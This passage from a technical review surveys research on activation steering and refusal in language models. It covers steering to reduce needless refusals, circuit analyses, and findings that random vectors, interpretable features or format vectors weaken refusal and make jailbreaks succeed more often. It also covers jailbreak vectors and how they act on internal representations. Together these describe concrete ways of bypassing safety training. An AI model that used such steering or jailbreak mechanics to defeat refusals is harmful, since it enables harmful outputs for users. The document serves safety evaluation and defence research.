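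Before steering, the researchers ran each model on sample prompts and sorted the replies to each task into answers and refusals. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the two averages as that task's direction. When a new prompt arrives, the system compares its activations with the stored averages to identify the task. If it identifies one of the harmless tasks with enough confidence, it moves the activations at a few layers towards the average for answers. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged.

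The system also adjusts the size of the shift by multiplying it by 1 − alignment, where

alignment = (cosine with answers − cosine with refusals + 2) / 4

A prompt with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a multiplier of 0.475, and one with the two cosines reversed gets 0.525. Unless the cosines differ a lot, the shift hardly varies between prompts, which may be why the multiplier contributed little to the results.

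The published rule for recognising tasks is harder to follow. Its confidence score measures how much more a prompt resembles a task's answered examples than its refused ones, so the score should be lowest for the prompts that most need steering. The working system presumably differs from this rule, because it steered 85.4% of prompts in a test on the tasks with the most refusals.

On 270 test prompts, needless refusals fell from 48 (17.77%) to 13 (4.81%) in Llama 3.1 8B and from 22 to 8 in Qwen1.5 7B. The improvement varied by task. In Llama, needless refusals fell from 46.7% to 8.9% on translation, but only from 36.4% to 18.2% on sentiment analysis.

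Maskey and colleagues also tried steering Llama at fixed layers without task-specific directions. A strong version reduced over-refusal to 7.03%, almost as low as with task-specific directions, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 46.57% to 43.66%. Some of its replies were garbled, and one kept repeating the word "assistant". The published examples label these replies as direct answers, so part of the apparent reduction in over-refusal came from unusable text. A weaker version barely reduced over-refusal and lowered MMLU accuracy even further, to 39.20%.

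MMLU accuracy stayed at exactly 46.57% with the full system and with every task-specific variant, most likely because MMLU questions do not resemble the stored tasks, so the system did not steer the model on them. That is an advantage for someone deploying the system, but it doesn't show that steering is harmless when active.

The results also depend on what counts as harmless. Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to translate a harmful instruction as an error, because translation is the task. A developer who worries that someone could use the translated text would count some of those refusals as correct and would see part of the improvement as a loss of safety.

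#### What happens to correct refusals

A follow-up study, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026), compared how task-specific steering and removing a single refusal direction affect correct refusals in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Refusal rate | Before | Single direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

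Task-specific steering was better because it eliminated needless refusals and preserved more of the correct ones, but it cut correct refusals by more than half. In the original study, restricting steering to recognised tasks was meant to leave correct refusals unaffected, so either the system recognised harmless tasks where there were none or the test included prompts on which eliminating needless refusals conflicts with preserving correct ones. The researchers recommend the technique only for tasks that a developer has defined in advance and is confident are harmless.

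Their geometric results help explain why removing a single direction works so poorly. Midway through the network, activations clustered mainly by task. Within each task's cluster, needlessly refused prompts lay a short distance from answered ones, in a direction that varied between tasks. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the general refusal direction. In the toy geometry, a push along the general direction would therefore need to be about 2.4 times as long as a push along the over-refusal direction to correct the same amount of over-refusal, and the full length of that push would also move activations away from correct refusals.

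The evidence is limited. The main analysis used 48 needless refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and 75 correct ones. Probes separated the two groups almost perfectly from the first layer, but the texts came from different datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected differences in wording.

### Steering towards safe answers

When a request is harmful, a developer may prefer a safe and relevant reply to a flat refusal. A character in a crime game, for instance, has to stay in the conversation without giving real criminal advice. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSteer, a method designed for this purpose. In one example, a user asks for insults for a pale person, and the steered model suggests telling the person to get some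 sunlight or asking whether they feel well.

The preprint *SafeSteer* (2025) calls this "refusal-evasion". The term more often means moving a representation out of the refusal region so that the model answers a request it would have refused. SafeSteer differs in trying to keep the content of the reply safe.

SafeSteer uses a constant shift. For each category of harm, the researchers subtracted the model's average attention activations on unsafe texts from its average on safe texts. They then added a multiple of the result at one layer, for every token. In some experiments, they discarded the smaller half of the differences between safe and unsafe activations, assuming these carried little information about harm.

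In Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe replies fell to zero in three categories of harmful question, from starting values between 80% and 92.5%. Llama 2 7B improved less consistently. In one category, its unsafe share fell from 80% to 65% with one set of harmless texts and to zero with another.

The choice of harmless texts also affected the quality of the replies. When the harmless questions matched the harmful ones in category, Llama 3's coherence ratings fell from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. With a general set of everyday instructions, coherence rose in one category and fell by 0.5 or less in the other two. The general set may have done better because it also pushes the model towards the style of ordinary helpful answers. Lower coherence makes the safety figures harder to interpret, because a garbled reply is usually safe too.

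These results provide little evidence about steering a model away from refusal. The versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 that showed large improvements had high rates of unsafe replies before steering, so they had little tendency to refuse. Ghosh and colleagues describe one of them as an "Instruct" model, but their paper links to base models, which have had no safety training.

They also steered the chat version of Llama 2, which does have safety training. With SafeSteer, between 2% and 7.3% of its replies were unsafe, and the rate was no higher than with two other steering methods in any category. But the table with these figures leaves out the unsteered chat model, so it doesn't show how much of the safety came from steering. Helpfulness was slightly higher than without steering in two categories and lower in the third. The main tables don't count refusals, so the evidence that SafeSteer avoids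 them comes from helpfulness ratings and sample replies. Ghosh and colleagues say that the method is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard, and that it sometimes fails on fictional stories and conversational prompts.

### Which parts of the network carry the effect

A shift at one layer can change the reply only through the layers that follow. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the path of such a shift in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections among its attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part) and feed-forward parts. They then ran each model on the same text with and without refusal steering.

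To find out whether a connection matters, a researcher can copy its value from the steered run into the unsteered run and see how far the next-word scores move towards the steered reply. Since the largest of these networks has almost 200,000 connections, Cheng and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of each one. They then kept the most important connections, reset all the others to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the effect survived:

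share recovered = (effect with the chosen connections − effect with none) / (effect with all − effect with none)

For example, suppose steering moves the score of the steered model's preferred next word from 2 points below that of the unsteered model's preferred word to 6 points above it, a change of 8 points. If the chosen connections alone put it 4.8 points above, they recover (4.8 + 2) / 8 = 85% of the effect.

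Between 8% and 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing, and in Gemma a random set twice as large as the chosen one recovered less than 10%. The effect is therefore concentrated, but not in just a few components. Even in Gemma, the smallest model, recovering 85% took about 900 connections. This fits a test by Maskey, Dras and Naseem, who replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 needless refusals.

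Cheng and colleagues also compared three steering vectors, one computed from a difference in means and two obtained by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same connections. A set of connections found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. The later layers respond to what the vectors have in common, which helps explain how quite different directions can all change refusal.

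An attention head's scores determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and its values determine what information it takes. The researchers steered the model while holding either the scores or the values at their unsteered levels. Holding all the attention scores fixed weakened steering by an average of 8.83%, while holding the values fixed weakened it by 64%. Cancelling the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward parts weakened it by 45%. These losses add up to more than 100% because the parts feed into one another.

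Refusal steering therefore changes the information passed between tokens while leaving its flow mostly unchanged. Cheng and colleagues calculated the steering vector's direct contribution to the values in individual attention heads and checked which output words it favoured. In one Gemma head, this contribution favoured words such as "forbidding", even for a steering vector that favoured no meaningful words when read directly. The researchers picked these examples from the top 20 words for each head, so they may look tidier than the full lists.

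The study covers only refusal and steers each model at one layer. Its connection analysis used only prompts on which steering had reversed the model's behaviour, so it explains how successful steering spreads through the network but reveals less about why steering sometimes fails.

### Why large shifts damage coherence

In the toy case, a longer push always moves an activation further from the refusal region, but in a real model, a long enough push produces nonsense. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by assuming that ordinary activations occupy a limited part of the space and that later layers have learned to process only that part. A small shift keeps the activation within that part, but a large one can move it outside, where those layers no longer work reliably.

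They describe the process with two formulas, which in simplified form are:

preference = (starting value + alignment × strength) × validity + constant

quality = starting quality × validity + constant

Preference is how strongly the model favours the target behaviour, and quality is how likely it is to produce a coherent reply that fits the task. Both are log-odds, so 0 means a probability of one half. Alignment measures how closely the push follows the direction that controls preference, and is 0 when the two are at right angles. Validity is close to 1 for ordinary activations and falls towards 0 as activations move away from their usual region.

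Suppose the starting value and both constants are 0, alignment is 1, and starting quality is 3. One curve of the kind that Xu and colleagues use is validity = 1 / (1 + strength² / 16), which gives these results:

| Strength | Validity | Preference | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 makes both columns worse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same pattern when steering models towards personas and styles. The target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence kept falling as strength increased.

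Xu and colleagues fitted their formulas to measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most cases the curves explained more than 95% of the variation. This gives the formulas only limited support, because the preference curve has as many as nine adjustable numbers, enough to follow many smooth shapes, and the fit doesn't rely on any direct measurement of how far the activations had left their usual region. The experiments covered personality traits, power-seeking and general concepts, but not refusal.

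Herbster and colleagues offer more practical support by comparing methods that move activations by different amounts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the constant shift and the two selective methods all raised honesty substantially, to scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, with similar coherence on single replies. In longer conversations, the constant shift led to much more repetition, both within and between replies, so a single reply may be too short to reveal the damage. The constant shift also damaged general abilities the most.

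Standard tests can also miss a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that scores for knowledge or fluency did not predict losses of coherence under steering, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model still writes well. When coherence falls, accuracy tends to fall too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.30 between the two in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Replies with the lowest coherence ratings were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with the highest. The correlation is modest, though, and many fluent replies will be wrong.

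A linear classifier cannot detect this kind of failure. In the toy case, pushing (2, 1) a distance of 20 against w gives a score of −19, far outside the refusal region. The score would be the same whether the model then wrote a useful answer or repeated one word until it reached its output limit.

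## How steering for other purposes weakens refusal

Developers steer models for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as getting replies in a fixed format, changing the tone or reducing over-refusal. Since 2025, several groups have found that this kind of steering can also make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The refusal rate often falls slightly on plain harmful requests and much more when a request comes with a jailbreak. Researchers disagree about the cause.

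### Random and harmless directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) first added random vectors to the activations at one layer of open models. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 families. For the larger tests, they drew 1,000 random vectors and tried each on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. A judge model labelled every reply safe or unsafe. It was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive replies as safe, so that a model that had broken down would not raise the number of unsafe replies.

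The first version of the study, from September 2025, reported that random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The 27% matches the rate for a single category, malware and hacking, in Llama 3 8B. Across all ten categories, the average was 17% in that model and 10% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The latest version, from 2026, reports 1% to 13%. Part of the drop probably comes from gentler steering, since the random vectors were longer than an average activation in the first version's test on all 100 requests and shorter than one in the latest version's.

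The researchers had people check 100 replies from Llama 3.1 8B that the judge had labeled unsafe, and they agreed with 94 of the labels. No one checked the replies labeled safe, so the true rates of unsafe replies could be higher.

The researchers then replaced the random vectors with 1,000 interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. These features weakened refusal about as much as random vectors did, although developers might expect a feature with a known, harmless meaning to be safer. On one harmful request, the features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors did, but across all 100 requests both averaged 4.6%. The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, accordingly describes the harmful potential of the features as comparable to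 that of random vectors.

Individual features varied widely around these averages. Of the 1,000 features, 817 got the model to answer at least one harmful request, 353 got it to answer at least five, and the most effective one got it to answer 35. One highly effective feature represented "brand identity", which a company might well use to control the style of its marketing copy. A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, even within the same category of harm.

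That makes screening features difficult. Suppose a feature breaks refusal on 5 of 100 requests. A developer who tests 5 of the 100 at random has about a 23% chance of finding at least one failure, and testing 20 raises the chance to only about 68%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that comprehensive screening is impractical because it would mean testing every feature against an ever-growing set of requests.

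They also tried the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public programming interface, which let users steer Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features. At the default settings, the model answered several harmful requests that it should have refused. Sometimes it gave a disclaimer and then complied, and sometimes it presented the harmful content as fiction. The researchers picked these requests as illustrations, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the model fails to refuse. They show that a person can steer a hosted model without having its weights if the provider offers steering.

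#### Format and helpfulness

*Steering Externalities* (2026) tests vectors that developers are more likely to use than random vectors or odd features, including ones that make a model more compliant or make it write in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Both came from harmless data, but both weakened refusal and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. According to the paper, this happens because steering makes the first few tokens of the reply less likely to begin a refusal and moves the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

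A toy calculation shows how the first change could happen. Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has three possible first tokens, "Sorry" with a score of 3, "Sure" with 1 and an opening brace with 0. Softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.84. If steering towards JSON raises the brace's score to 5, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.12, although its own score has not changed. The model could still write a refusal inside the braces, but if its training taught it to refuse mainly through the opening words, it can no longer start a refusal in its usual way.

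### Efficacy, specificity and robustness

A developer who steers against over-refusal has more reason to expect trouble, because the target behaviour is so close to the one that must stay. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, set out what such a developer should check. Efficacy is whether steering changes the target property, which here means answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Specificity is whether steering changes only that property, and they divide it into three kinds:

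- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, stay intact.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. For over-refusal, the model must still refuse requests that are actually harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change in conditions, such as a jailbreak added to the harmful request.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier studies of steering and found that most had checked fluency or general performance. Only two had checked control specificity to any extent, and none had checked robustness.

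They then tested five methods on four small chat models. The first, difference in means, was described earlier. The second uses a linear probe's weights as the direction. The third trains a vector directly to make the wanted replies more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines this training with a probe. The fifth is the partial removal described in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, which protects the direction for correct refusals. To give the other four methods similar protection, the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of wanted behaviour.

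The table below gives the unsteered model's score in percent and the changes in percentage points. "Harmless answered" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The two safety rows use harmfulness scores from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. For the jailbreak row, the researchers combined 25 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet with 100 harmful requests.

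| Model | Measure | Before | Difference in means | Linear probe | Trained vector | ReFT-r1 | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answered | 84 | +8 | +10 | +4 | +5 | +9 |
| | Safety, plain requests | 97 | −4 | −10 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| | Safety, with jailbreak | 55 | −28 | −30 | −19 | −23 | −25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmless answered | 84 | +10 | +10 | +4 | +10 | +7 |
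| | Safety, plain requests | 88 | −2 | −3 | +5 | −3 | +5 |
| | Safety, with jailbreak | 60 | −16 | −14 | −5 | −18 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless answered | 68 | +32 | +29 | +16 | +28 | +28 |
| | Safety, plain requests | 95 | −8 | −8 | −3 | −7 | +1 |
| | Safety, with jailbreak | 92 | −15 | −8 | −9 | −11 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmless answered | 63 | +18 | +11 | +14 | +15 | +9 |
| | Safety, plain requests | 92 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
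| | Safety, with jailbreak | 60 | −16 | −12 | −16 | −15 | −10 |

Across all 20 combinations, safety fell by an average of about 1 point on plain harmful requests and about 16 points under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé also describe the losses in Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%. They divide each loss by the starting score, so a fall of 30 points from 55 is a 55% loss.

Steering left general abilities mostly intact. The main exception was the trained vector in Qwen, which cut accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33% and made the text much less fluent. The same vector reduced safety under jailbreaks by only 5 points, the smallest drop in the table, but it left the model barely usable.

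Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods that most reduced over-refusal often also caused the largest drops in safety under jailbreaks. This holds fairly well within a model, as with the linear probe in Llama 3.1 8B, but not between models. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gains in answering harmless requests and some of the smallest losses in safety, perhaps because it resisted jailbreaks so well before steering.

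Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training examples had little effect on the loss of safety under jailbreaks for three of the four methods (difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1). For the trained vector, it reduced the average loss from about 23 points to 12, but also reduced the average improvement on harmless requests from about 16 points to 10.

#### Why jailbreaks expose the loss

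The researchers plotted Qwen's activations in two dimensions to find out why plain requests and jailbreaks gave such different results. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. Steering against over-refusal raises compliance in exactly the area where the jailbroken requests lay.

The same thing can happen along a single line. Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 1. A needlessly refused request scores 1.5, a plain harmful request scores 5, and a harmful request with a weak jailbreak scores 1.8, so the model refuses all three. Steering that lowers every score by 1 brings the first request down to 0.5, which corrects the needless refusal, and leaves the plain harmful request at 4, still far above the threshold. The request with the jailbreak drops to 0.8, so the model answers it, though it would have refused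 if only the jailbreak or only the steering had been used.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what the model represents, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. How the researchers tuned the steering may also have contributed. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and with plain harmful ones. This selection protects refusal of plain harmful requests, but it couldn't protect against jailbreaks because it didn't include any.

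Steering for a different purpose gave a similar result. Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models did so more often, and mostly kept their accuracy on questions without a passage. But when the passage was on a related topic and did not answer the question, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 percentage points. In Qwen, it fell from 25% to between about 1% and 8%. The problem therefore isn't limited to refusal, although all the evidence comes from models with no more than 8 billion parameters.

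### Overlap with the refusal direction

When steering weakens refusal by accident, the simplest explanation is that the steering vector points partly against the refusal direction. This idea goes back at least to 2024, when *Who's Asking?* (Ghandeharioun et al.) steered models towards different impressions of the user. Some of these user personas made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, and the geometry of a persona's steering vector predicted its effect on refusal.

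Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the explanation on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and a survival instinct. To compute each vector, they presented multiple-choice questions, once with an answer filled in that showed the trait and once with one that did not, and averaged the differences in activations. They steered the models with each vector in both directions and at several strengths, on plain harmful requests and on the same requests with two simple jailbreak templates.

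On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, steering towards some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. It was hard to predict a trait's effect from its meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the success rate, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it.

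The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, the researchers measured how fast the attack success rate changed with steering strength:

slope = (success rate at strength 1.5 − success rate at strength −1.5) / 3

If the success rate is 10% at a strength of −1.5 and 40% at 1.5, the slope is 10 points per unit of strength. Under one of the two templates, the correlation between slope and cosine was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors that pointed against the refusal direction reliably raised the success rate. In the sixth, the smallest Qwen model, the correlation was 0.15. Under the other template and on plain requests, the correlations for all six models ranged from −0.78 to −0.99.

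These correlations are strong, but each is based on only nine vectors. Li and colleagues also found that the success rate changed more steeply with the cosine in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But the cosine doesn't measure the vector's length. If the vectors in the larger models were longer relative to what refusal depends on, that alone would make the response look steeper.

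Steering affected harmless requests in the same pattern. In the Qwen models, a vector for self-awareness, which points strongly against the refusal direction, reduced needless refusals, while the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased them. A developer who measured only attack success would have mistaken the second vector for a safety improvement.

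#### Removing the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the loss or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting each steering vector's component along the refusal direction. They then steered with the remaining vector, which is at right angles to that direction.

The overlap is probably not the whole cause, because the corrected vectors still affected refusal. The average change in attack success, counting rises and falls alike, shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, under the template with the clearest effects, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Some of the remaining change may be noise, because an average of absolute changes can't reach zero unless every change does, but noise is unlikely to account for 17 points.

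Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, so a vector at right angles to one of them can still oppose the others. Or later layers may transform the corrected vector's effect so that it opposes refusal again. Either would also explain why overlap predicts the effect so well even though removing it does so little, because the cosine with one direction would indicate how strongly a vector interferes with refusal in general.

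#### The case against overlap

Korznikov and colleagues, however, reject simple alignment with the refusal direction as the main reason steering weakens refusal. They compared that direction with the 30 features that had broken refusal on the most requests, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. The most effective feature, which broke refusal on 35 requests, had a cosine similarity of 0.005. They suggest that steering instead interferes with nonlinear parts of the computation.

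Their results with random vectors support the same conclusion. Almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random vectors got Llama 3.1 8B to answer at least five harmful requests. If the vectors worked through a shared cause such as the refusal direction, a vector that worked on one request should also work on many others, but most did not.

A steering vector with a small cosine to the refusal direction could still weaken refusal if the vector is long. For example, a vector as long as an average activation, with a cosine of −0.02, moves the activation against refusal by 2% of that length. This could be enough to stop the model from refusing a request close to the refusal boundary, and different requests may be close to different parts of that boundary. The researchers also measured the cosine against only one refusal direction, so their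 results do not rule out the explanation based on several directions.

The two groups may both be right, because they studied different kinds of vector. Trait vectors computed from differences in means may weaken refusal largely by opposing it. Random vectors and isolated features may weaken it by moving activations out of the region that later layers handle reliably, which would disrupt refusal along with other behaviour.

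To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to test both kinds of vector in the same model, at the same length, with the same requests and judge. One useful experiment would be to steer the model and then, at every later layer, reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its unsteered value. If the model started refusing again, the vector must have worked through that direction, even if the two were at right angles at the layer where the vector was added. Repeating the experiment with a set of refusal directions would test the explanation based on several. If the model still failed to refuse, and its replies stayed coherent, the cause would have to be something other than those directions.

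In a follow-up study, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used an optimisation procedure to find the part of a steering vector that damages safety, while preserving the vector's intended effect and limiting needless refusals. The search yielded a single direction. Removing it from the steering vector substantially reduced the damage, even under types of attack not used in the search. This suggests that the damage comes from a distinct part of the vector rather than from general disruption. It does not by itself show that this part represents refusal, because the search selected for whatever restored safety. A useful next test would be to remove the same direction from random vectors and see whether they become harmless too.

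### What to measure before release

A developer can measure the loss of refusal without knowing its cause, by comparing the model that will ship, with its final vector, strength and system prompt, to the same model unsteered. *Steering Externalities* recommends that developers red-team steered models, which means having testers deliberately attack them. Jailbreaks are the most important part of this testing, because a developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have approved most of the steered models in Goyal and Daumé's results. Some of the jailbreaks should be ones that weren't used to choose the vector or its strength, since a vector tuned against known attacks may still fail against new ones.

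The developer should also measure needless refusals and check general abilities in each model. MMLU accuracy changed by as much as 12.3 points in one of the models Li and colleagues tested, although they describe scores on knowledge tests as virtually unchanged. It is also useful to compare the results with steering by a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does as much damage as the chosen one, the problem is probably the strength of the steering, and a better direction may not help.

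A small test can miss rare failures. If steering leads a model to answer 2% of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests will show no failures about 13% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, had their models pick the most probable token at every step, so each request had one fixed reply. Deployed models usually sample their tokens, so the developer should send each request several times at the settings that users will have. The developer should also have people read a sample of the replies that the judge labeled safe and of those it labeled harmful.

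## What prompt-based jailbreaks do to internal representations

A prompt-based jailbreak changes the model's activations by changing the input text, without altering the weights or editing the activations directly. Researchers can measure the change by running the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They call the average difference over many requests a jailbreak vector. If very different jailbreaks produce similar vectors, they may get past refusal in the same way, and one defence might work against many of them.

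### Measuring the shift

Suppose two harmful requests have activations of (4, 5) and (5, 4) on their own, and (3, 2) and (6, 1) with a jailbreak. The jailbreak shifts the first by (−1, −3) and the second by (1, −3), so the jailbreak vector, which is the average shift, is (0, −3). The opposite shifts in the first coordinate cancel out, leaving the shift of −3 in the second coordinate that both requests share.

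Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared such vectors using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types included role-play, rules about style or format, requests hidden among harmless tasks, and nonsensical optimised strings. Their main analysis covered four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They repeated parts of it on three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which resist most of these jailbreaks.

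For each of the four main models, they kept the 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked well enough to study. Only two or three types worked that well on each Llama model. They computed one vector per type from 282 pairs of prompts, using activations from a middle layer at the end of the user's instruction.

### How similar the vectors are

In the four main models, the vectors for different jailbreak types had mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. In a 2024 preprint of the study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, most similarities lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Because activations tend to cluster in part of the space, Ball and colleagues also computed two control vectors. One came from translating the harmful requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other from comparing happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors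 were to each other, although the difference was smaller in MPT.

Cosines of this size are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they seem, because all the jailbreak vectors start from the same plain requests. Suppose the average representation of the plain requests is (1, 0, 0), one jailbreak moves it to (0, 1, 0), and another moves it to (0, 0, 1). The two end points have a cosine of 0, but the jailbreak vectors, (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.5 because the same starting point is subtracted from both.

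The Italian vector shares that starting point but was less similar, so the starting point can't explain all of the similarity. Translation doesn't surround a request with extra instructions, though, as many jailbreaks do. Adding harmless instructions of the same length to the requests would show how much of the similarity comes from the extra text alone.

### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

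Ball and colleagues also tested whether the vectors have similar effects. For each jailbreak type, they reran a model on 20 jailbroken requests it had answered, subtracting a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. They did this with every type's vector and, as a control, with a random vector of the same length. Llama Guard judged the replies, and the researchers checked them by hand.

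The test used only jailbreaks that had worked, so the success rate started at 100%. Subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced it to an average of 5% or less in each of the four main models, while subtracting the random vector left it at 57% to 71%. Even the vector from the meaningless strings stopped role-play jailbreaks. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals, but subtracting the random vector sometimes produced answers that no longer addressed the request. In one case, the random vector reduced the success rate to zero only because Vicuna 13B wrote nothing but a line break.

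Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism. Another explanation is that subtracting any of these vectors makes the model more likely to refuse in general. Joad and colleagues found that quite different directions can all trigger refusal, so subtracting one vector could block many jailbreaks even if each bypassed refusal differently. The test used only harmful requests, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on the harmless questions in MMLU, by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen, the model in which it stopped nearly every jailbreak, and by up to 5 points in the Llama models.

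### A weaker representation of harm

Ball and colleagues propose that jailbreaks work by weakening the model's representation of the request as harmful. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with nearly the same wording, and used the difference between the mean activations on the two sets as a harmfulness vector. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations for successful jailbreaks. At the end of the instruction, the similarity was lower with a jailbreak than without one in every model, though the drop was small in MPT.

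Jailbreaks that caused larger drops were not clearly more successful. One of the types with the largest drops hid the request among harmless writing tasks and succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. In Qwen, a role-play jailbreak that succeeded about 96% of the time caused a smaller drop.

The researchers also removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the earlier tests. The vectors remained nearly as similar to one another but became worse at restoring refusal. The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded after each kind of subtraction.

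| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The published summary gives 35.4% for Llama 3 8B as well, apparently by mistake. The detailed results for that model average 18.8%. The Llama results are also less certain, because each is based on only 37 to 50 jailbroken requests.

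Removing harmfulness reduced the vectors' advantage over a random push by about 70% in the two Vicuna models and Llama 2, about 50% in Qwen and Llama 3.2, 20% in Llama 3 and 3% in MPT.

A small component of a vector can account for much of its effect. Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and −0.4 with the harmfulness vector. Removing the harmfulness component from both lowers their cosine only to (0.6 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.52, even though that component affects refusal the most. The remaining similarity must come from something else, which could be a second mechanism or just the extra text.

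The harmfulness vector also may not represent harm. Ball and colleagues tested it by adding it to harmless requests, which made the models refuse, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. They also measured it at the end of the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow refusal more than harm. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over every token of the instruction, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. Some of the drop they measured may therefore have been a weaker tendency to refuse.

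#### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Ball and colleagues measured the drop only for successful jailbreaks, not for failed ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak, and trained a classifier to score harmfulness from the model's attention. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the classifier were guessing.

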